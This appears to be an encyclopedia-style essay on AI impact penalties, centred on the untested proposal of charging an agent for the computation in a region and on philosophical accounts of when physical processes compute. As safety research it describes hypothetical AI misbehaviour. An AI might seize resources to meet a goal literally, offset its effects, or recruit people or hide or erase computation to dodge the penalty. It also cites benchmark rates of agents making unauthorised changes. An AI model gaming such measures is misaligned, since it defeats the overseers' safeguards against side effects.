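# Measuring an AI's impact by the computation performed in a region

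## Impact penalties and the difficulty of saying what counts as a change

An impact measure is a rule that assigns a number to how much an agent's behaviour changes the world. An agent is any system that picks actions in pursuit of a goal. AI safety researchers became interested in impact measures because a designer could subtract the number from the agent's reward, so that the agent would favour a way of doing its job that leaves most other things alone. One proposed measure is the amount of computation that takes place in a region of space over some period. This proposal has had little published discussion, and it is easiest to understand in light of older ones, for which researchers struggled to say how far one course of events differs from another.

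### Why penalise impact at all

*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2015) starts with three ordinary instructions: make paperclips, filter the spam in this account, and cure this person's cancer. A weak AI would probably follow them as people intend, but a very powerful one could satisfy their wording in ways people don't intend. It could take control of the Earth's resources to mass-produce paperclips, then launch colonies to other planets for more material. It could stop the spam by shutting down the internet, and remove the cancer by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body.

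The natural repair is to add prohibitions, but the list has to grow as the AI becomes more powerful. A ban on killing has to be followed by a ban on imprisoning people, and then by rules about happiness, liberty and free will. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes the same problem in a simpler machine. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path. Its designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and nobody can be sure of having thought of everything. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopaedia-style article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, adds that such a list is especially fragile once an AI can affect things it couldn't affect when the list was written.

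An impact penalty would replace the list with a general reluctance to change things. It assumes that side effects, meaning changes an agent causes that its task did not call for, are harmful on average. Amodei and colleagues expect this because such changes push the surroundings away from a state that may already reflect what people prefer. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) divide an agent's reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its surroundings whatever the task. Designers are more likely to get the second part wrong, because it has to cover everything that could happen beyond the task. A penalty on large changes is a coarse approximation to that part, since some changes do no harm and others are welcome.

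Side effects already occur in routine office work. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 frontier language models on 201 office tasks and found unauthorised changes in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that reached the requested goal. Ambiguous requests carried the highest risk, but tasks with a structural trap and no ambiguity still averaged 8.4%. The benchmark could count these changes because its designers had specified what the user authorised, whereas an impact measure has to work without that specification.

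### A goal minus a penalty

Armstrong and Levinstein write the general form as

U = u − μR

Here u is the score for the task, such as the number of paperclips made, and R is the impact measure. The weight μ sets how much impact matters relative to the task, and the product μR is the impact penalty. The agent picks the plan with the highest expected U.

The task score u needs an upper bound that the agent can nearly reach without extreme effort. If u had no bound, making enough paperclips could outweigh any finite penalty. Suppose instead that u ranges from 0 to 1, and that doing nothing scores 0 on both u and R. Any plan for which μR exceeds 1 then has a negative U, so it scores worse than doing nothing, however well it does the task. R has no bound in the general scheme, so a sufficiently drastic plan should always score worse than doing nothing.

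Much depends on the weight. An invented example, with three plans open to an agent that should make a thousand paperclips, shows how:

| Plan | u | R |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Make the clips in the factory and stop | 0.9 | 1 |
| Seize the surrounding city to make certain of the clips | 1 | 100 |

If μ is above 0.9, the agent does nothing. If μ is below about 0.001, the small gain in certainty outweighs the penalty and the agent seizes the city. Between those values, the agent makes its clips and stops.

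Designers will not know these thresholds in advance. They might start with an enormous μ and lower it until the agent does something useful, a procedure that Armstrong and Levinstein describe and distrust. The AI might do nothing through a million small reductions, and the next reduction might skip the safe range and land in the dangerous one. Their worse worry is that people could report and discuss the mere fact that an AI did something, which could affect later AI research, economic policy or philosophy. Every useful action would then have a large R, and there may be no safe range.

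*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) gives some evidence on the side effects of a penalty. It tested language-model agents that do favours for one another, sometimes at the expense of an absent team. A penalty on harmful favours cut the rate of harm in the test's trap cases from 43.9% to 24.1%, but it also cut the rate at which agents granted favours from 77.5% to 70.5%. The penalty reduced some useful cooperation even though it targeted one named harm, which is far easier to define than impact in general. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) improves on a fixed weight μ by adjusting it during operation, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur. But μ only scales R, so if R is nearly the same for a harmless plan and a catastrophic one, no value of μ will separate them.

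### Compared with what?

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into two parts that a designer can choose separately. The baseline is the course of events used for comparison. The deviation measure is the rule for calculating how far the actual course of events is from that baseline.

Three baselines are common in this literature. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began work. It counts every later change against the agent, including changes caused by weather or other people, which gives the agent a reason to interfere with those changes. The inaction baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing from the start. It doesn't count changes that would have happened anyway, but the agent may gain by offsetting, which means causing a second change only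 to cancel the first in the measure. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would have been had the agent done nothing at its latest step, given everything it had done before. It counts each effect once, when the agent causes it, and undoing the effect later doesn't remove the penalty.

Even with a perfect baseline, a designer would still need a way to measure deviation from it. The difference between two states of the world depends on how the designer describes them. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which is a constant feature of a room under one description and a source of constant change under another.

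### Counting the things affected, and adding up the atoms

Yudkowsky's article works through the obvious ways to measure impact, starting with counting how many of the world's variables the agent affects and having it affect as few as possible. This fails because every action affects everything in its future light cone, the region that a signal no faster than light could reach. Twitching a thumb, for example, moves atoms, which changes their gravitational pull and eventually exerts an infinitesimal force on atoms at the other side of the galaxy. Even deciding what to do moves electrons in a processor. Every option therefore has the same, maximal count, so the penalty doesn't change which option the agent chooses.

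The failure could also appear late. An AI with a crude picture of the world, in which each action has only a few consequences, might look careful throughout its training. Once it learned enough physics to see that everything affects everything, it would lose that restraint, possibly when its operators could no longer shut it down.

Measuring amounts looks better than counting, because the thumb's pull on a distant atom then adds next to nothing. On this version, impact is the sum over all atoms of how far each one is likely to end up from where it would have been had the agent done nothing. Yudkowsky is generous to the idea. An AI might conclude that there are, strictly speaking, no atoms, only quarks or quantum fields, so the measure needs a notion of distance that carries over from one physical theory to the next. He supposes for the sake of argument that someone has found one. Write π₀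 for the policy of doing nothing, πₖ for any other policy, and o for the outcome. The impact of πₖ is then the expected distance between the two outcomes:

E‖(o | π₀) − (o | πₖ)‖

This measure fails because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences soon grow into large ones. A butterfly flapping its wings may determine whether a hurricane forms on the other side of the world a year later. Practically anything an agent does will therefore eventually rearrange the atmosphere's molecules, and the sum of their displacements will be vast for every action. Choosing where the molecules go adds little to that sum, so the penalty would barely discourage an agent from deliberately causing a hurricane or destroying a target with lightning.

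In the paperclip example, suppose chaotic disturbance adds 10,000 to R for both active plans and nothing for inaction. The modest plan now beats doing nothing only if μ is below about 0.00009. At any weight that low, seizing the city beats the modest plan, because the penalty on its extra 99 units of impact is smaller than the extra tenth of a point it gains on the task. No value of μ therefore makes the modest plan the best option. Lindner and colleagues make a general argument for the same dilemma, that in an environment highly sensitive to the agent's actions, the agent either does nothing or is hardly restrained. They add that the tendency towards inaction grows as agents get better at predicting detailed consequences, and that making agents worse at prediction would not solve the problem, since avoiding side effects depends on foreseeing them.

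Displacement would be a poor measure of impact even in a predictable universe. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) repeats an older argument about an AI whose actions leave the Earth very slightly unbalanced. Over a billion years, the imbalance shifts the orbits of the planets by an amount the AI can estimate. Killing every human would displace far less mass than this, so it would count as a much smaller impact.

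### Twenty million questions

Coarse-graining means describing the world by a limited set of large-scale features and ignoring finer detail. In *The mathematics of reduced impact*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Armstrong (2012) proposed doing this with a huge and deliberately varied set of measurements, which he called "twenty million questions". His examples include the GDP of every country, the volume of sewage pumped through every city, the price of tickets to travelling circuses and the quantity of pesticide used on strawberries. Two possible worlds belong to the same group if all these measurements are very similar in both, even if their molecules are arranged differently. The measure then compares how probable each group is with the AI and without it.

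By 2015 the millions had become billions, with the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io among the variables, and Armstrong and Levinstein had a formula. They let the AI's activation depend on a signal that has a tiny chance of failing on its way through a wire. X is the event that the signal gets through and the AI starts, ¬X the event that it does not. V_w stands for the values that all the chosen variables take in a world w. Then

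R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

or, in words, the largest difference that the AI's activation makes to the probability of any one group. Nobody has to measure the variables, since the AI works from its own best estimate of R. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of variables (thirty yes-or-no questions already yield about a billion), and the hope is that no route to great power leaves all the answers undisturbed. Designers do have to leave out variables tied too closely to the AI itself, such as its own electricity consumption.

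Using probabilities gives this approach a chance of coping with chaos. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. Because he ate apricots and not biscuits, he votes for Alice, and Alice wins. The consequence is large, but nobody could have predicted it, and the AI's choice of breakfast barely changed each candidate's chances. As the 2012 post explains, the AI has to estimate the two probabilities before subtracting one from the other. If it instead estimated the typical gap between the two actual futures, it would still get a large number, because hurricanes will predictably strike in different places even if the AI has no idea where. One of Naiff and Goel's formal versions, an average of the largest gap between the features of the two worlds, seems to have the same problem, since two outcomes can differ even when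 their odds are identical, as two throws of a fair die usually do.

The formula with the maximum can miss a large change when there are billions of groups. Each group may be very improbable both with the AI and without it, so no single probability can change by much. R then stays near zero even if the AI has moved the world into an entirely different set of groups. Summing the differences over all groups, which the 2012 post also considers, avoids this problem.

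Yudkowsky raised a more drastic objection in the comments under that post. He argued that a heavy penalty on changing the world gives an AI a motive to control it, because an AI that must keep millions of features on their expected paths has a reason to deploy nanotechnology on a massive scale to cancel out butterfly effects. Another commenter replied that the AI can always do nothing, so if the task score is bounded, any plan sure to incur a large enough penalty scores worse than doing nothing. He added that chaos tends to keep an action's effects from showing up in the probabilities. Suppose a hurricane depends on a million small events, any one of which can flip the outcome. If one of them is a fair coin toss, the chance of a hurricane is 50% whatever the AI does to the others.

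That reply seems right about chaos, but some large consequences are predictable. A third participant imagined an AI asked whether a certain program ever halts. The true answer is yes, which proves a theorem that leads to new applied physics and then to a new source of energy. The AI can foresee this in outline, and refusing to answer would also reveal that the answer matters. In this case the probabilities do change, so the AI again has an incentive to intervene and change them back.

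The approach also depends on who picks the variables and how well they choose. Armstrong conceded in 2012 that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while barely changing GDP, or could tamper with how it receives the figures. According to the later paper, an extremely powerful AI might set the variables to whatever values it liked, so the scheme has to stop the AI before it becomes that powerful. Lindner and colleagues also note that chaotic effects can show up in coarse features, such as the weather on a given day.

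A designer would rather measure a single physical quantity than millions of miscellaneous variables. Unlike atomic displacement, that quantity would have to be nearly the same whether or not a robot carries a box across a room, regardless of how the weather turns out afterwards, but far larger if the robot's plan involves covering a continent with factories or sending probes to other planets.

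## The proposal to count computation, and the argument for it

The amount of computation in a region is one candidate for that quantity. The robot's controller needs only a little computation to carry a box, but covering a continent with factories would presumably take an enormous amount, for planning, design and control of the machines. Nobody appears to have published a formal version of the proposal. AI safety writers have come close to it in forum posts and comments, and the version below is a reconstruction from those.

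### Near relatives of the proposal

In 2012 a commenter on *The mathematics of reduced impact* suggested penalizing a paperclip-making AI for the negentropy it used. Negentropy is, roughly, the order in a physical system that can still be used to do useful work, and both manufacturing and thinking use it up. The AI would stop making clips once the penalty for making another outweighed that clip's value to it.

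Another participant asked what the designer would measure. If the penalty covered negentropy use in the whole universe, the AI would eventually stop making clips, but it would also take over the universe to prevent anyone else from using up negentropy. If the penalty covered only the supplies meant for the AI, it would steal from elsewhere, or get others to make clips out of resources the penalty didn't cover. A designer would like to penalize the AI when it thinks and moves but not when people do, and a further reply pointed out how hard this is if the AI can't tell itself apart from them.

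Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) proposes a measure that penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a wide range of goals. The measure has no term for computation, but Turner suspected that an agent trying as hard as possible to minimise its impact would have an impact by trying, because further deliberation uses energy. One of his open questions is whether a designer could make optimisation-related activities count as more impactful, so that the agent would settle for a good enough plan and stop searching for a better one.

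### A version with numbers in it

Choose a region and a period, and let C be the amount of computation that takes place there. As before, π₀ is the policy of doing nothing, and π is any other policy. The computation footprint, F, is the amount of computation put down to the agent. In its simplest form it is the expected amount under the agent's policy minus the expected amount under the baseline:

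F(π) = E[C | π] − E[C | π₀]

F takes the place of R in the penalty, so the agent picks the plan with the highest expected u − μF.

Suppose a closed site has ten people and one server, which can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. An AI on the server has to make 1,000 paperclips in a day. The region is the site, and the period is that day. If the AI keeps the server fully busy, the server performs 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations, called one server-day here. If the AI does nothing, the server is idle.

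Suppose that making the clips this way scores 0.9 on the task and uses one server-day of computation. A more drastic plan fills the site with a thousand servers to check and recheck the clips, which scores 1 but uses a thousand server-days. If μ is measured per server-day, the AI makes its clips and stops for any μ between about 0.0001 and 0.9.

The weather eliminated this range when impact meant the displacement of atoms, but it doesn't when impact means computation, because where a storm forms barely changes the expected number of operations on the site. This advantage would disappear if moving air counted as computing. Whether it does depends on what makes a physical process a computation.

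The same question arises for the ten people, since many scientists and philosophers regard the brain as a kind of computer. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. His estimates from the brain's known mechanisms ran from about 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, and he gave less than a 10% chance that matching the brain would take more than 10²¹. These are estimates of how fast a computer would have to be to do what a brain does, so a count that includes people has to use them as a stand-in for the number of operations the brain itself performs.

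If a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, each person on the site accounts for one server-day of computation, and the ten people together account for 8.64 × 10²⁰ operations. At 10¹³ operations a second, the ten together would account for a tenth of a server-day, and at 10¹⁷, for a thousand server-days. So whether the site's computation is mostly human or mostly machine depends on which estimate for the brain is right.

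### Whose computation?

"The computation in a region" could mean the computation of the AI's own program, the computation that the AI causes, or all the computation that takes place there. The table gives each amount in server-days, assuming that a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second.

| Plan | The AI's own | Caused by the AI | All on the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Make the clips with the one server | 1 | 1 | 11 |
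| Also bring in nine servers and start other programs on them | 1 | 10 | 20 |

The AI's own computation is the easiest to log, but it is the same in the last two rows, so a penalty on it would mostly discourage thinking and would not discourage the AI from starting other programs. One version of this idea applies a small penalty to every bit the system flips while it reasons, and the penalty rises steeply as the total grows.

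A charge on computation would probably make the system cope less well with unfamiliar situations. Looking up a stored answer is the quickest way to handle familiar inputs. Simulating the process that produces the inputs is the most general way, but it takes vastly more computation, so the charge pushes the system towards stored answers. As Lindner and colleagues observed, an agent has to foresee side effects to avoid them, so the charge could make it more careless about the changes that an impact penalty should prevent. A participant in the 2012 discussion asked whether an AI under the negentropy charge might get stuck on including the charge for calculating its own charges, and the same question applies to a charge on computation.

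A count of the computation that the AI causes includes the nine extra servers. It also differs from a count of the AI's own computation if the server would have been busy anyway. If the server would otherwise have spent the day processing someone's accounts at full load, the AI's own computation would still be one server-day, but total computation at the site would be no higher than in the baseline.

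Counting all the computation on the site has the same problem that the 2012 commenters found with a universal charge for negentropy. The AI could reduce its penalty by stopping other people's computing. If brains count, people account for ten of the eleven server-days in the table's second row.

Subtracting the baseline does not remove this incentive. The baseline total is the same for every plan, so subtracting it lowers every plan's penalty by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The designer must also avoid rewarding the AI for a fall in computation below the baseline, for example by treating a negative F as zero. Even then, the AI could offset its own operations by stopping somebody else's. The argument for the proposal is strongest when the penalty counts the computation that the AI causes and gives no reward for reducing the total below the baseline.

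### What the count would register

The clearest case is an AI that converts matter into computers. Armstrong's post opens with an out-of-control paperclip AI that fills the universe with paperclips or with ever better ways of counting the ones it already has. An AI that kept building machines to count its paperclips would have a huge footprint, even if it never harmed anything on a list of prohibitions. So would an AI that hijacked idle computers. A commenter on the post considered an AI barred from affecting anything outside its box for an hour, and thought this would most obviously prevent it from breaking into a few supercomputers for extra processing.

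The proposal counts copies of the AI in the same way. Each copy that runs all day on its own server adds a server-day, and nobody has to decide whether the copy is still the same agent. Turner claimed a similar advantage for his measure, under which creating a powerful successor has about as much impact as being one.

Simulated people are a harder case for other impact measures. Suppose a penalty compares the world with and without the AI only once, fifty years after the start. An AI in a sealed box could simulate any number of people in the meantime and incur no penalty if it erased everything before the comparison. A count of computation that covered the inside of the box for all fifty years would include every operation of those simulations.

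This case comes from a wider worry about the amount of computation. Alex Altair's 2012 LessWrong post *Computation Hazards* defines a computation hazard as a large negative consequence that "may arise merely from vast amounts of computation". Its main example is a program that predicts human behaviour by modelling people in great detail. If someone asks it what an engineer will do if he is given a certain contract, the easiest way to answer may be to simulate his mind. If the model is accurate enough, it may itself be a person who can suffer, and who dies when the program ends the simulation. The program might also simulate a powerful agent, which could then try to gain influence outside the simulation.

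Altair's general argument is that a larger computation is more likely to run a hazardous algorithm, other things being equal, because a large computation will probably run many different algorithms and many algorithms are hazardous. The extreme case is Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction from 1964 that tests every possible hypothesis against the data, including some that would be detailed descriptions of people. Altair lists limiting the size or complexity of computations as one precaution, but he accepts that such a limit would generally also keep a system below general intelligence.

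A commenter replied that the danger depends on what people choose to simulate and has little to do with the amount of computation. He doubted that a blind search through algorithms would run anything sentient for long enough to matter, even if the solar system were turned into computers powered by all the Sun's energy. Altair agreed that running most algorithms was unrealistic, and said he had included the case mostly for philosophical interest and completeness. He also worried that "computation hazard" might not be a natural category.

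The commenter's objection weakens the case for treating computation as dangerous in itself, but counting computation could still help limit how many people an AI simulates. If 10¹⁵ operations a second is enough to simulate a person, the site's server could simulate about one person in real time, and a limit of one server-day would cap the number of people at roughly one. The limit would apply equally to a day spent simulating someone in pain and a day spent planning how to make paperclips.

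### The argument in four premises

The case for the proposal can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A plan that remakes the world needs far more computation than the baseline contains.
2. The extra computation falls inside the chosen region and period.
3. Somebody can count that computation, or the AI can estimate it in advance.
4. A plan that adds little computation changes little that matters to people.

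If the first three premises are true, any plan to remake the world has a large footprint and, with a suitable weight, will score worse than doing nothing. Those premises don't cover smaller harms, such as an AI killing one of the ten people on the site. Only premise 4 implies that a plan with a small footprint won't involve such harms.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Safe impact measure*, sets the standard that premise 4 would have to meet. A safe measure must capture every change to anything a human might care about, with no odd case in which an action rated low-impact destroys a great deal of value. He adds that the measure must not raise so many false alarms that no plan stands out as low-impact. None of the four premises rules out false alarms, since a long and harmless calculation also has a large footprint. The next three sections discuss premise 3. The section on the choice of region discusses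 premise 2, and the section on harm that takes little computation discusses premise 4.

Arguments about what a powerful AI would want give premise 1 some support. *Computation Hazards* predicts that a sufficiently intelligent agent will try to acquire computing hardware and energy. A participant in the discussion of Armstrong's post argued that an AI with goals only for its own region would have no reason not to turn the rest of the universe into computers that helped it optimise that region. Both predictions are about a hypothetical maximiser. The second also poses a difficulty for premise 2, because the new computers would be outside the region. Another participant suggested designing the AI to distrust any result computed elsewhere. That would make outside computers useless to it, but the first participant replied that it would still have no reason to protect anything outside the region.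 It might, for instance, build self-replicating machines with controls that worked only inside its region.

A rough calculation about human projects also supports premise 1. If each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, a project that occupies 100,000 people for three years takes about 10²⁸ operations, including those performed during sleep and leisure. The site's server would need about 300,000 years to perform as many. If remaking the world takes close to that much thought, and an AI doesn't need vastly fewer operations than we do for the same thinking, then an AI doing the work by itself could hardly fit it into a day's normal use of one server.

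An AI could avoid a large footprint by persuading those 100,000 people to carry out its project. Their brains would have been active for the three years anyway, so the total would hardly rise above the baseline. The 2012 commenters expected their paperclip AI to respond to a penalty for using negentropy by getting others to do its work, and a penalty on added computation would give an AI the same reason to recruit people.

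The count could also miss the computation used to find a plan, which can be much greater than the computation used to carry it out. The AI might have finished that search before the period began, perhaps during its training, or it might have copied the method from a textbook.

Better software could also let an AI do more with a fixed allowance of operations. If a new algorithm let it do the same planning with a thousandth of the operations, a weight that had restrained it before might no longer do so, even though its plans would have the same consequences. Turner considered a similar case for his own measure, in which an agent suddenly had a solar system's worth of computing hardware. He thought the measure would still allow it about the same total impact, but that it might make several times as many paperclips by using its allowance more efficiently.

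Premise 1 is therefore most plausible for an AI that has to add new machines and do most of the thinking on them during the chosen period. It is much less plausible for an AI that can redirect people and computers already at work.

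## When a physical process counts as a computation

On the closed site, a processor switches voltages, ten people think, a rock warms in the sun and the air moves. A computation footprint should count the processor and perhaps the people, but if it also counted the rock and the air, the weather could make up most of the total. Philosophers have argued for decades about which physical processes count as computation, mostly because they wanted to know whether a mind is a kind of program. They weren't writing about impact penalties, so the consequences for the footprint are inferences from their arguments.

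In the mathematical sense, a computation is a set of abstract states with rules for moving from one to the next. A physical system implements a computation when it carries that computation out. A system can resemble a computer model without implementing the model's computation. Programs can simulate rivers and planetary systems, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, it doesn't follow that rivers and planets compute.

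### The rock that runs every program

The most permissive view is the simple mapping account, which goes back to papers that Hilary Putnam published in the 1960s. On this view, a system performs a computation if someone can match its physical states to the computation's states so that the physical changes come in the right order. Suppose a rock warms by one degree a minute:

| Time | Rock | Machine that alternates | Machine that switches on and stays on |
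|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 10°C | 0 | 0 |
| 12:01 | 11°C | 1 | 1 |
| 12:02 | 12°C | 0 | 1 |
| 12:03 | 13°C | 1 | 1 |

The rock alternates between 0 and 1 if we read 10°C and 12°C as 0 and the other two temperatures as 1. It switches on and stays on if we read 10°C as 0 and the other three as 1. The rock warms in the same way under both readings.

Putnam later used this looseness to argue against the idea that a mind is a program. In the appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary object implements every finite-state automaton without inputs or outputs. A finite-state automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for which state follows each one.

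*Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) goes through the proof. It divides a period, such as the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07, into as many intervals as the machine takes steps. Putnam held that an ordinary object is never in the same total physical state twice, because it is always exposed to radiation and gravity from things that change with time. Each interval therefore has its own set of physical states. If the machine should be in state A during the odd minutes and B during the even ones, the proof defines A as "any of the physical states from the odd minutes" and B as any of those from the even minutes. The object then passes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A. The same method works for any other sequence, and so for any machine of this kind.

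John Searle reached a similar conclusion in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), with a less detailed argument. He thought that under the right interpretation, the wall behind him implements WordStar, a word processor of the time. In his view, physics alone doesn't settle what a thing computes, because that depends on an observer. Ian Hinckfuss had earlier given the example of a pail of water, in which so much happens at the microscopic level that it might briefly run a human being's program by chance.

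If Putnam is right, the footprint is useless. His argument sets no limit on how finely someone may divide the day, so a pebble on the site could be counted as performing as many operations as the server's 8.64 × 10¹⁹, or a million times more. The amount of computation C is then infinite under both the AI's plan and the baseline, and the difference between them is undefined. Capping the count for each object wouldn't help, because every object would reach the cap whatever the AI did. Yudkowsky's count of affected variables failed in the same way, because every option got the same score.

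### What the rock would have done

Chalmers objects that the rock matches only a single run of the machine. A cloud at 12:02 might have cooled the rock and broken the alternation. A real implementation must follow the machine's rule from any given state, however it got there. It must also have the structure for steps that the run never reaches. Hardware running a word processor, for example, must be able to print on command, even on a day when nobody prints.

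That requirement is easy to meet for automata without inputs. Chalmers imagines an object with a clock, a part that reliably runs through a series of distinct states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it. Marks on a rock could serve as the dial. The clock makes the sequence reliable, and the spare dial settings provide physical states to represent the automaton's unused states. Any object with both parts therefore implements every automaton without inputs.

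Inputs make trivial implementations harder to construct, because the next state then depends on the input. But an object with a dial and a record of everything it has received still implements every automaton with the same outward behaviour. Chalmers compares a machine that outputs zero for every number with one that works out whether the number is prime but still outputs zero. If the first machine has a dial and a record of its inputs, it also counts as testing for primes by this standard. A footprint that was the same for both machines would be of little use.

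A real computer's state has many parts, one for each memory cell or register, and each part changes in a way that depends on some of the others. Chalmers's remedy is to require each part of the computation to correspond to its own region of the physical system, and the dependencies to hold for every combination of states that the parts could be in. An object could still meet these conditions trivially if each part stored the complete past of all the parts. With three parts, however, these records would triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they would be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as long as at the start. No realistic object could store them, so in practice the wall doesn't run WordStar. Chalmers admits that his conditions may be too strict, since ordinary computers move data between physical locations while a program runs.

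Chalmers's test depends largely on steps that don't happen, whereas a footprint counts steps that do. Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, defends a weaker form of Putnam's result, on which every open system reproduces one particular run of a program over a limited time. If a designer counted every run that something on the site reproduced during the day, the count would again include the pebble. The designer would have to use Chalmers's test to decide which objects compute before counting the steps those objects take.

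An AI could try to exploit this by disconnecting every circuit that the day's inputs won't use. The remaining circuits would work as before, but the machine could no longer respond properly to other inputs, so on a strict reading it would no longer implement the program. However, the AI would first need to find out which circuits it could disconnect, and that would usually take much of the computation it hoped to hide.

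Air is harder to exclude. Chalmers accepts that every system implements some trivial computation, and denies only that every system implements every computation. Collisions between air molecules follow laws and connect separate parts, so they may qualify as computation. At room temperature, a cubic metre of air has about 10³⁵ collisions a second. If each one counted as an operation, the server's 10¹⁵ operations a second would be a negligible share of the total. Even after subtracting the baseline, the footprint would mostly measure how much the AI's plan had warmed the room, because warming a sealed cubic metre of air by a hundredth of a degree adds something like 10³⁰ collisions a second.

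Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini's book *The Physical Signature of Computation* (2024) offers a reason to leave the air out. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the book adds the condition that an observer must be able to learn exactly as much about the course of the computation from a physical state as from the computational state it stands for. The rock fails this condition because an observer can tell from a temperature of 12°C that the machine has reached its second 0, but can't tell from the symbol 0 alone which 0 it is. Anderson and Piccinini also argue that, even in a computer, finding the computation requires ignoring much of the microscopic cause and effect. If so, counting molecular collisions doesn't measure computation.

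### What the machine is for

Piccinini had earlier proposed a narrower view, the mechanistic account. It treats a computing system as a mechanism, meaning a set of organised components with functions. One of those functions must be to process something by rules that refer only to differences between parts of what is processed, whatever the material. An abacus can therefore do the same addition with beads that a chip does with voltages. A stomach has components with functions, but it doesn't compute, because digestion depends on the particular chemicals. Rocks and weather don't compute either, because they have no functional organisation.

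Judging by function is a clear improvement for measuring a footprint because it excludes the air without any argument about molecules. But it needs an objective way to determine a component's function. Otherwise, whether something computes would again depend on the observer, as Searle argued. The site's server has an obvious function because people built it to compute, but an AI that builds new machines also decides what they are for. It might learn to get answers from a chemical reaction in a tank whose official purpose was to make glue, and a designer who relied on official purposes would miss that computation.

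Faults cause a different difficulty. On Piccinini's mechanistic account, a broken server that gives wrong answers has failed to perform its computation, which fits how engineers talk about errors. On a purely causal account, it has performed some other computation. The designer of an impact measure would probably want to count the server's operations either way, since it might still be running a factory.

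The account also leaves it uncertain whether the ten people compute. *Does Every Physical System Compute?*, a blog post defending the account, limits computing in the interesting sense to special systems such as digital computers "and perhaps brains". In a comment on the post, Nicholas Denyer suggested the simpler criterion that a system performs a computation if we can use it to perform that computation.

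### Whether a computer needs a user

*When does a physical system compute?* (Horsman, Stepney and colleagues, 2013) defines physical computing as the use of a physical system to predict the outcome of an abstract process. For example, to add the binary numbers 01 and 10, someone encodes them as voltages in a machine, lets the machine run, and decodes the final voltages as 11. The user must have a well-tested theory of how the machine works, because otherwise they would have no reason to trust that the decoded answer is the sum.

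The rock is not useful in this sense. The mapping in the table came after the temperatures, so nobody could have relied on the rock to work out an unknown answer. Horsman and colleagues think the claim that everything computes is either false or a trivial renaming of physical processes.

Even if computing needs a user, in most cases an AI couldn't keep its machines' work from being counted by running them without a human user. Horsman and colleagues don't require the user to be human, conscious or acting intentionally, so an AI that loads data into a thousand servers and acts on the results is itself the user.

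The difficult cases are machines whose results nobody reads. If the AI in the sealed box erases its simulated people without looking at the results, nobody decodes an answer. On a strict interpretation, there was then no computation to count, even though the same circuits switched as in a simulation that someone studied. The AI could also wait until after the counting period to read its results. Whether the servers had computed during that period would then depend on what the AI did afterward.

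*Abstraction/Representation Theory for Heterotic Physical Computing* (2015), which uses the same framework, suggests a way to close this gap. It defines a computer as a device that can support the whole cycle from encoding to decoding, and computing as the use of such a device. A designer could count what the computers on the site can do, whether or not anyone uses them. The idle server would count as one server-day under every plan, and bringing in nine more would add nine server-days, even if nobody read their output. But the AI could use the existing server as heavily as it liked without raising the count.

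Horsman and colleagues also note that changing only the decoding can change which computation a machine performs. A logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high computes AND for a user who reads high as 1, but OR for a user who reads low as 1. This matters a great deal for working out what a system is thinking, but less for measuring a footprint, because the gate operates equally often under both readings.

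### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) try to derive which computations are running from beliefs about the world. They wanted a theory of an agent that regards itself as part of the physical universe, and such an agent has to work out where its own program is running. They reason that if a program is running, something in the world depends on its output, so someone who examined the world closely enough could learn that output.

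The definition starts with a finite list of programs and a finite set of possible states of the physical world. A hypothesis gives the likely states for each combination of program outputs. An operation called the bridge transform then finds which combinations can't be distinguished using the state of the world. If a program has the same output in all of those combinations, it counts as running.

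Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp comes on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The total variation distance between the two distributions, which can range from 0 to 1, is 0.7. Kosoy and Appel prove that the chance the program is not running is then at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the output made no difference to the lamp, that chance could be as high as 1. A rock's temperature doesn't depend on what WordStar does with a document, so it gives no reason to think WordStar is running.

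This gives a principled answer to Putnam, but the answer depends on how much the agent knows. The agent must be uncertain about what the programs output, and part of this uncertainty must have no probabilities attached. Kosoy explains in the comments that if the agent has ordinary probabilities throughout, more or less every program counts as running all the time under the transform, which is close to Putnam's conclusion. Even in the full theory, any fact assumed in the hypothesis counts as physically present. For instance, the universe is always running 2 + 2. An AI that learned more about the outputs of programs would have to count more programs as running, even if the machines around it hadn't changed. Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is an objective fact about what is running, and tentatively answer "possibly".

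The theory identifies which programs are running rather than counting operations in a place, and Kosoy remarks that space and time are "not really the right parameters". A thousand servers running one program on the same input would reveal no more about its output than one server does. If a designer described only the physical states of the site, a slip of paper with a program's output on it would count as much as a server that had computed the output.

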